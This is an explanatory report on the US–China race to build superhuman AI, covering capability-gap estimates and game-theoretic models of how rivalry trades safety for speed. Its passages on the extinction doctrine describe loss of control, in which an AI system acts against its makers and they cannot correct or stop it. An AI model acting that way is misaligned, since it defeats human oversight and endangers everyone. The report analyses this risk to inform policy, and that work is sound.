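# International rivalry over building the first safe superhuman AI

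## What is being raced for, and what states want from it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, engineering, persuasion and military planning. Nobody has built it. A nearer goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" more loosely, for AI in general.

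Companies in the United States and China are working towards superhuman AI, and governments have begun to treat the outcome as a matter of national power. The White House's plan for AI is titled "Winning the Race". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that "every month counts" because the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Whether he is right depends on what the first country to build such a system would gain.

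### Why coming first might matter

Some experts expect the winning state to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and sets out its steps.

The process begins when AI systems can do most or all of the work of AI research. The pace of research then depends on the best available AI rather than on human researchers, so the leader improves faster because it is ahead, and the gap widens without further effort. Shortages of chips or energy might slow this, though believers in the doctrine expect AI to ease those too, for instance by designing better chips. The leader then turns its research capacity to weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, large coordinated swarms of drones, and missile defences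 good enough to make nuclear deterrence unreliable. Finally, it uses its superiority, or the threat of it, to shut down every other country's AI program, which makes the lead permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote often, thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

Other experts hold what the same paper calls the replacement doctrine. They expect AI to take over a large share of human work and speed up science and economic growth, but not to produce a weapon that lets one state prevail over all the others. If they are right, a country that comes second loses markets but keeps its independence. A later section covers the debate over which side is right.

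### What the word "safe" adds

The dominance doctrine rests on the assumption that the builders of a superintelligence will be able to control it. Adherents of the extinction doctrine, the remaining group in Amadori and colleagues' taxonomy, agree with the dominance camp about the technology's speed and power but reject this assumption. They expect loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and the makers cannot correct or stop it. They think the likely result is human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

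A state that builds a superintelligence it cannot control gains nothing by winning the race, because its own citizens are as exposed as everyone else's. In an ordinary arms race, a country that rushes a faulty missile into service loses a missile and its rivals benefit, but a faulty superintelligence may bring disaster on the rivals too. A government could therefore rationally prefer a careful rival's success to its own reckless attempt, provided that it does not mind the rival's success too much. Theorists use the term "enmity" for how much it minds, and their models of the race depend heavily on it.

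### Military security, wealth and prestige

Governments want advanced AI for several reasons, and a rival's success hurts each of them to a different degree.

Military security is the reason officials cite most readily. A government that believes the first superhuman AI would bring a decisive advantage has reason to hurry even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone, because it cannot be sure its rival is equally restrained. The rival reasons the same way. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Suppose a nuclear power uses AI to build a working missile shield, intending only to protect its cities. Its rival can no longer count on being able to retaliate, so it builds more missiles or speeds up its own AI project. The first state now faces a larger threat than it did before it built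 the shield, though neither government wanted a conflict.

Wealth is easier to share, because one country's growth does not have to reduce another's. If AI developed in one country yields a cheap cure for a disease, patients elsewhere can take it too. A richer neighbour is also usually a better customer. States still quarrel over who collects the profits and who controls the supply.

Prestige is the standing a state gains in the eyes of others from a visible achievement, above all from being first. This makes it a positional good, meaning that its value to one holder depends on others not having it. An Olympic gold medal is an example, since it would be no honour if every runner received one. Military superiority is also positional, because two states cannot each be stronger than the other, but security is not, since both can be safe.

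The pursuit of prestige discourages caution because states gain prestige from fast, visible launches, and the public cannot see an accident that six more months of testing prevented. Prestige also helps to raise money, so laboratories and ministries that want larger budgets have an incentive to describe a rival as close behind, whether or not it is.

### Three dangers under one word

People who call an AI project a "security" question may mean any of three dangers. The first is loss of control over the AI. The second is theft, in which spies or hackers copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and so obtain the model itself. The third is war, because a state that expects to lose the race may attack or sabotage the leader's project while it still can. Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a deal partly to avoid such "last-ditch military attempts".

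Measures against one danger can make another worse. A government that fears war may try to get so far ahead that nobody dares to attack, but rushing cuts the time for testing and makes loss of control more likely. A government that fears theft will impose secrecy, which also keeps safety researchers on different projects from learning from one another, a worry the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised in his book *Superintelligence*. One reply is that secrecy also slows the race by stopping rivals from learning how to make AI more capable, so its net effect on safety is unclear.

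### Three arrangements

How strongly states want these things, and how serious the dangers are, depends on who is competing with whom. Three arrangements cover most of the possibilities, and they differ in who shares the system, the cost and the credit.

| Arrangement | Who has the system | Who pays | Who takes the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | All the partners, under common rules (or nobody, if they agree on a halt) | The partners, in agreed shares | The partners jointly |
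| Two-country rivalry | The winner alone | Each country, for its own project | The winner alone |
| Bloc competition | Members of the winning bloc, probably on its leading state's terms | Members, each with what it has: chips, money, data | Mostly the leading state |

Cooperation removes much of the reason for war and lets states share safety research, but it requires verification, which is a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Governments must also give up the prestige of being first alone. The incentives are harshest in a rivalry between two countries, because the winner takes everything in the table, though negotiation is simple because only two governments have to agree. A bloc is a group of states that pools chips, money, data or rules for AI, and excludes and competes with other states. Its smaller members gain access to a system they could not build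 themselves, but they depend on the state that leads the bloc. The excluded states have a motive to form a bloc of their own.

### An early statement of the problem

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik expected governments to take over AI development. He thought the American military would at some point confiscate the work from Google or Facebook, unless it was already ahead in secret. He named a race between the United States and China as one reasonable possibility, and argued that hostility between states would tempt them to skimp on safety and use AI as a weapon.

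Tomasik's remedies were mostly those of nuclear arms control, such as better verification and stronger treaties. He also proposed one that treaties cannot provide, observing that there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won. He acknowledged the limits of such agreements, quoting the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that none had ever stopped a technological change that the United States both wanted and was able to make. He also quoted the legal scholar John McGinnis, who thought a global agreement on AI weapons unrealistic, partly because such weapons bring a state prestige as well as strength.

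A friend warned Tomasik that talk of an AI race might start one. The worry had some basis. When the philosopher David Chalmers discussed advanced AI with cadets and staff at West Point, their consensus was that the United States would not prevent its creation, because doing so would only make it likelier that a foreign power got there first. Tomasik thought the risk of speaking openly was small, because the idea was already in popular films and governments that considered the problem decades ahead would have time to negotiate. Thirteen years later, the rivalry he guessed at is here, private companies still build the leading systems, and governments have mostly not used the time to negotiate.

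### Who leads in late 2026, and by how much

American companies lead, followed by Chinese companies. At the end of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, scored 65 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Europe is further behind. On a different index, the French company Mistral's Medium 3 scored about 135 in May 2025, below the 139 that China's DeepSeek had reached with a model from January.

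That second index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one number. Its publisher, the research group Epoch AI, has used it to measure the American lead in months. For each day since 2023, the group calculated how much earlier an American model had reached the level of that day's best Chinese model. The lead averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen, in data that end in December 2025. Every model at the frontier over that period was American.

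For 2026 the nearest equivalent is a comparison of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this is a rough proxy for comparing the two countries. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the index. The four-month estimate uses a generous rule, which counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead of a closed one in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. If the open model must have a strictly higher score, the lag grows to six months. The eight-point gap also implies a longer lag, of nearly seven months, because the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

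This estimate does not directly compare China with the United States, and it leaves out models that companies have built but not released. Another reason it probably understates the gap is that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers cannot practise on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

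*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), places two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. On simulated networks without active defenders, where a model has to carry out a long attack unaided, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. It also does not claim that Chinese developers will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October, estimates that a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven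 months behind on hacking.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a wider range of skills and found it about eight months behind the best American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the usual estimate of seven, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

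Not everyone agrees that China is behind. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* K3 did trail only the two newest American models on one general index. But when British and American government testers set it to attack software, it fell far short of the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That test was also narrow, with 41 tasks of one type. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, but even a small performance gap can take many months to close.

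Most of this evidence fits a gap of roughly six to nine months, which may be growing. Tom's Hardware expects a gap of up to nine months if tighter American limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms and American defences against distillation both hold. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities.

The value of such a lead depends on how fast the technology moves. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a seven-month lead amounts to about eight points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI that does its own research made progress ten times faster, the same lead would amount to about 80 points, more than three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. People who believe a lead could bring a decisive advantage have this faster progress in mind, while those who don't expect it see a commercial head start. American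 officials and advisers have not settled on how far ahead of China would be far enough. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that none of the people Zilan Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer.

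## Game models of how rivalry changes caution

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Since 2013, theorists have used it to work out how much safety competing AI developers would give up to finish first. Their models need inputs that nobody can measure yet, such as the chance that a rushed project ends in disaster, so the probabilities below are illustrations, not forecasts. The models are more useful for showing which changes make a competitor more or less careful, and why.

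### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later papers take as their starting point. In it, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability c is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

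A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 1, a team that goes from full precautions to none gains as much as the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams. At µ = 10, it gains only a tenth of that gap.

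Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth at the time, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The teams are in identical positions, so suppose they all choose the same safety level s, which gives each of the n teams a 1/n chance of winning. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

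- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, whatever the number of rivals.
- Its own win is worth s to it, because it succeeds with probability s. A rival's win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the team gains ε × se/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. That costs it ε/n.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, at se/µ = 1/n. Solving for s gives

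s = µ/(en),

with a ceiling of 1. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams run a risk of 1/2 and five teams a risk of 4/5. At zero enmity everyone takes full precautions, because the only reason to hurry in this model is to stop somebody else from winning.

### What the teams know about one another

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Let each team learn its own capability x but nobody else's. A strong team expects to win and can afford to be careful, whereas a weak one has to gamble. Suppose that safety rises in proportion to capability, s = kx. A team that cuts its safety slightly overtakes the rivals who are slightly more capable than it is, and weighing gain against cost as before gives ke(n − 1) = 1 − k. Hence

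s = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. The strongest team always wins, so the probability of disaster is the average of 1 − s over the strongest team's possible capabilities. That comes to 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) as long as µ is below en − e + 1.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can narrowly overtake it by choosing s − Δ, which is then its probability of success. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It is indifferent when s − Δ = s(1 − e), or s = Δ/e. This is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. For µ up to e, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

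The formulas give these probabilities of disaster at µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Among moderate rivals, public knowledge of every team's capability is safer than private knowledge, where each team knows only its own. Among bitter enemies, the two are equally dangerous at µ = 1, and private knowledge is safer at higher µ.

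More competitors usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the formulas give a risk of 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

The rule s = Δ/e also applies to theft, although Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss it. If a spy gives the second-placed project half of the leader's advantage, Δ halves, and so does the leader's safety if it was below the ceiling. Theft can therefore cause an accident at the leader's laboratory, even though the leader has lost only part of its lead.

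Armstrong and colleagues saw little chance of changing µ, which depends on the technology, except by steering research towards methods that reward risk-taking less. They had more hope of lowering e, by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and of lowering n, by merging projects.

### Five states or two blocs

Merging competitors into blocs does not reduce the risk if enmity rises enough to offset the smaller number of competitors. In the no-information case, the number of competitors (n) and their enmity (e) enter the formula only as the product en. Five states with a mild mutual enmity of 0.4 have en = 2. If they form two blocs that regard each other as mortal enemies (e = 1), en is still 2, and the risk at µ = 1 stays at 50%. Going from five competitors to two reduces the risk only if the enmity between the blocs is less than 2.5 times the enmity between the separate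 states.

The comparison depends a little on what each side knows. If each side knows its own strength, the risk is 68% for the five states and 67% for the two blocs. If everyone knows everything, the five states are safer, with a risk of 60% against 67%.

These figures hold µ fixed and treat a bloc like any other team. A real bloc would combine its members' chips and researchers, which could widen its lead over the other bloc or bring the two level. The comparison suggests checking how much hostility an alliance adds towards those it leaves out, if it promises to make AI safer by reducing the number of competitors. But if the five states already had an enmity of 0.6, en would be 3, and two blocs would be safer even at full enmity.

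### Adding prestige and blame

Armstrong and colleagues model enmity, which is what a competitor loses when a rival succeeds, but not prestige, which adds to what the winner gets. The formulas below extend their no-information case and are not in their paper.

Give a state that wins safely a bonus of P on top of the 1. Winning instead of losing is now worth s(1 + P) − s(1 − e), or s(e + P). Each unit of lost safety costs it 1 + P in the cases where it would have won anyway. Setting s(e + P)/µ equal to (1 + P)/n gives

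s = µ(1 + P)/(n(e + P)).

With two states, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, raising P from 0 to 1 cuts safety from 1 to 0.67, so the chance of disaster rises from zero to about one in three.

The prestige bonus P gives a state more to win, which encourages haste, but also more to lose from an accident, which encourages caution. The effect on haste is stronger whenever enmity e is below 1. Prestige in effect raises enmity from e to (e + P)/(1 + P), which in this example is from 0.5 to 0.75. States with e = 1 behave as before, since they already treat the race as all or nothing. Prestige therefore reduces caution among states that would otherwise have been fairly untroubled by each other's success.

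Public acclaim reduces safety more if it comes at launch, before anyone can tell whether the system is safe. Suppose whoever finishes first receives a bonus Q and keeps it even if a disaster follows. The same steps then give s = (µ/n − Q)/e. In the example above, a launch bonus of 0.25 cuts safety from 1 to 0.5, whereas a bonus of the same size for a safe win cuts it only to 0.83. A launch bonus of 0.5 cuts safety to zero.

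Concern for standing can also make a state more careful. Suppose that a state which causes a disaster suffers an extra loss L, because others blame it. Its own win is now worth s − (1 − s)L, and each unit of lost safety costs 1 + L. The result is

s = (L + µ(1 + L)/n)/(e + L).

For two states with µ = 1 and e = 1, a loss of L = 0.5 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.83, and the risk of disaster falls from one in two to one in six. At L = 1, both states take full precautions. Blame can deter carelessness only if people survive to assign it and can trace the accident to its source, so it should deter a serious but limited accident much better than it deters human extinction.

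### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

Governments argue about racing more simply, as a choice between going ahead and holding back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models that choice. Two countries each pick a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

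Accelerating against a restrained rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The whole analysis turns on whether this is more or less than c. Take A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.25, so that the gain is 1.5. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| This country | The other country | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 7 | 7 |
| Accelerates | Baseline | 7.5 | 6.5 |
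| Baseline | Accelerates | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 6 | 5 |

At c = 1 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and both end up with 6 when they could have had 7. At c = 2 a country no longer gains by accelerating against a restrained rival, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual acceleration is stable too, because a country that holds back alone drops from 5 to 3.5. This is a coordination game. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each needs enough confidence that the other will hold back before choosing it.

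Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose whether to accelerate in every round until AGI arrives. Each country can threaten to accelerate forever if the other does so once. The threat works best when AGI is probably still far off and restraint brings reasonable benefits in the meantime, for instance through commercial products. It weakens as AGI comes nearer, because a country about to win everything has little future cooperation to lose. Countries that expect to want restraint later therefore have reason to arrange it early.

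The report is more pessimistic than it might be because it assumes that everyone bears the full loss c as soon as one country accelerates, even if the careful country wins. Holding back alone therefore never makes the world safer, and in every version of the game a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption, and only the winner's safety counts, as in the 2013 model. It also allows a disaster to be worse than losing to a rival. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

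Each of two states either races, with a safety level of 0.85, or pauses, with a safety level of 1. A state receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A disaster causes a loss of C, which can be greater than 1. The leader is ahead by Δ, and σ is how unpredictable the contest is. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). If only one state races, it gains 0.15 on its rival, equal to the safety it gives up.

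Comparing the expected payoffs yields two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses:

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

Above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races:

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Here s is the safety level of a racing state, B is (1 − s)/σ, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. For two states that are exactly level, the formulas give these values:

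| Winner's advantage W | Unpredictability σ | A joint pause is stable from | Each pauses regardless from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

In the top row, evenly matched rivals race if they think a disaster would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a coordination game like RAND's. Above 8.9, each pauses whether or not it trusts the other. The lower rows show that restraint is easier when the prize is smaller or the contest is less predictable.

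A lead can give the two states different interests. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does once C passes 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion, and it resembles what opponents of a one-sided American pause fear China would do. In the model, the leader still prefers to pause because it expects to win anyway and fears an accident more than a defeat.

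Much of the argument depends on the value of 0.85, which represents a 15% chance that racing ends in catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this estimate on surveys of AI researchers. In one large survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Median estimates for human extinction are closer to 5%. If a racing state had a safety level of 0.95, a joint pause between level rivals would become stable only once C reached 2.9, rather than 1.6. Anyone who believes that losing control means extinction will probably put C far above either number, so in practice people are more likely to dispute the 15%.

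The model's "pause" is also milder than a permanent ban. It represents slow, careful development in which safety research succeeds. When both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize, and its system is certain to be safe. A state that doubted whether any amount of time would make superintelligence safe would have to calculate differently.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes since 2023. These show growing concern among researchers and voters, but they are weaker evidence about the leaders who would decide, given that the White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race".

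### Holding back while watching a rival

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that, like real developers, can change speed over time and respond to their rivals. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, meaning the state of safety research and the institutions that deal with AI, improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time, at a rate called the hazard. A firm's profits grow at a rate of α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate of β for each unit of its rival's, with α larger than β.

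Pacing means deliberately holding AI progress to a speed that safety work can match, which here is g. The firms pace or race depending on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff for the hazard is (1 − g)(α − β). If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains capability faster by 1 − g, and a joint advance raises each firm's profits at the rate α − β. When the hazard is below this cutoff, the extra growth is worth the danger. Either firm can secure that growth by racing, so lasting restraint is impossible.

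The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, which is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone. It loses the full benefit α of its own progress and gets nothing back, because its rival never slows. When the hazard is above this cutoff, perpetual racing is not an equilibrium, since a leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are possible.

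With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9. Two level firms each earn 0.40 per unit of their initial profit if both pace forever, and 0.34 if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would earn by continuing to race, so neither firm can secure the higher payoff from mutual pacing on its own.

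When pacing succeeds, the leader waits while the firm behind races to catch up, and then both advance as fast as safety does. The leader waits only if safety isn't too far behind. Otherwise waiting would sacrifice too much growth while existing capabilities remained dangerous, so the leader keeps racing. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach before capabilities get far ahead of safety. Faster safety research also helps, because it lowers both cutoffs when the hazard is constant. Patience helps when the hazard grows with the distance above safety.

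Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In another version of the model, a firm's new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can then race undetected during the lag and keep the lead it gains, even if its rival responds as soon as it finds out. When the hazard is between the cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough.

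The longest tolerable lag is much shorter when AI seems less dangerous, so restraint then requires more openness. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a lag of 0.61 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, it gives 0.09, about a seventh as much. American companies tend to use their best models internally for months before release, which creates the kind of lag the model describes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest stationing outside evaluators inside the companies to report on progress before deployment.

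In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger comes from advancing the technology, not from using it. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, competition pushes the technology further than a monopolist would, but only up to a limit. In one example, making the prize depend on being ahead raises that limit from 1.0 to 3.5 on their scale of technology. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain, because neither expects the other to notice its restraint in time.

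Doubts about a rival's sanity have a similar effect. If a firm thinks its rival is fairly likely to keep racing whatever the danger, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it moderately trusts its rival, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible.

### How much of the haste comes from the contest

A competitor in these models hurries because it wants to beat its rivals and because it counts only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. These two reasons are easy to confuse. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure each one for three AI companies racing from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

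When the companies in the model race, they put 50% of their computing power into making AI more capable. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every company to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%.

If early arrival no longer improved a company's chance of winning the commercial prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. By that calculation, the contest for the prize accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan instead first makes each company count all the danger it adds, the probability falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The contest's share averages 65% over both orders, but would average 44%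 if racing carried a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. He concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company can still choose its speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Even if the audits led every company to raise safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also governed their speed. If one company alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut capability research only to 35%, and the probability would fall only to 57%.

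Gan presents these figures as illustrations, and they depend on a scenario he took largely from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed 50% speed, so the contest's importance is partly an assumption of the model. For a period shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces that speed. The direction of the result looks more reliable than the percentages. Where competitors can choose their own speed, they are likely to offset part of any improvement in safety by racing faster.

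### Why information hurts in one model and helps in another

In the 2013 model, telling two bitter rivals how capable they are raises the risk from 50% to 67%. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, hiding capabilities makes restraint harder. The two results are compatible because the models differ in what a competitor can do with the information.

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level only once. A team that learns its rival is close behind can't observe the rival's choice before making its own, reward the rival for going slowly, or threaten to speed up in reply. It can only cut its own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing how fast to go, and each knows that if it sprints, the other will too. This deters cheating only if the other firm sees the sprint soon enough. Two firms that are exactly level can hold a slower pace together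 quite safely, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, closeness makes the race very dangerous when teams know each other's positions.

The effect of a disclosure therefore depends on whether the competitors have a formal or tacit arrangement to reciprocate each other's restraint. Without one, both sides have a reason to hurry when they learn that China is six months behind, but if they have an arrangement, learning that neither has begun a forbidden training run gives them both a reason to stay slow. Armstrong and colleagues came close to this point when they noted that secrecy can hinder building trust and reaching agreements.

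Some increases in openness can do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, when trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection tempts each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. This can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Early stopping becomes stable again only if detection becomes faster still.

Public tests rank American and Chinese models within weeks of their release, so each country knows roughly where it stands and can no longer easily remain ignorant. Both can still hide the systems they have built but not released, which a partner to an agreement would most need to see.

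### From firms to states

Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. write about countries. Gan writes about companies, as do Fudenberg and Koh, who think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Some of the assumptions made about companies fit countries better than others.

The common danger also applies to governments, and it may influence them more than it influences firms. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* care only about their lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society, as a government should.

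The model assumes that both sides profit when both advance equally, which is true of economic growth but not of positional goods such as prestige or military superiority. For these, β comes close to α, so the lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), falls towards zero while the upper one stays the same. With α = 2 and g = 0.5, raising β from 1 to 1.8 widens the range in which both racing and pacing are possible from 0.5–1 to 0.1–1. This takes the model to its limit, but it suggests that states competing mainly for rank have little to gain from racing together and could hold back even when the danger is low. They could equally race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

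States have a harder time observing each other's AI systems than companies do. A company has to deploy a model to earn money from it, so it reveals the model sooner or later. An intelligence agency can benefit from a system for years without showing it to anyone, so the delay before rivals discover it may have no upper limit.

Treating a country as a single decision-maker is also doubtful. RAND's model assumes that governments steer their companies, but in the United States private companies still largely set the pace. Roussel and colleagues add that elected leaders play a second game at home, where a four-year term can reward choices that hurt the country in the long run. Leaders' impatience for short-term rewards makes pacing harder.

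States can also attack or sabotage the leader's project, a choice that none of the six models gives its firms. In the games that end with the first superintelligence, the outcome for everyone depends on how safe the winner's system is, but a losing state could still finish its own, less carefully built system unless the winner stopped it. A government can impose a common rule on how fast companies move, whereas states would have to agree on one themselves.

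## The Moon race: a contest for prestige

The United States spent about $22 billion building the first atomic bombs and $98 billion landing people on the Moon, in 2008 dollars (Stine, 2009, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*). The bomb was a weapon for a world war, but the Moon program, Apollo, had almost no military use. President Kennedy, who ordered it, told his officials that he was "not that interested in space". He wanted prestige. Because he and his advisers admitted this freely in private, Apollo is an unusually clear example of how the desire for prestige can set a state's goal, release money and affect safety.

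### From Sputnik to the choice of the Moon

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Until then, most people abroad had thought the Soviets were far from challenging the American lead in science and technology. In July 1959 the US Information Agency (USIA), which handled American publicity abroad, reported a "revolutionary revision of estimates of Soviet power and standing". Before John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, his advisers wrote a review that listed five motives for a space program apart from missiles, with national prestige first.

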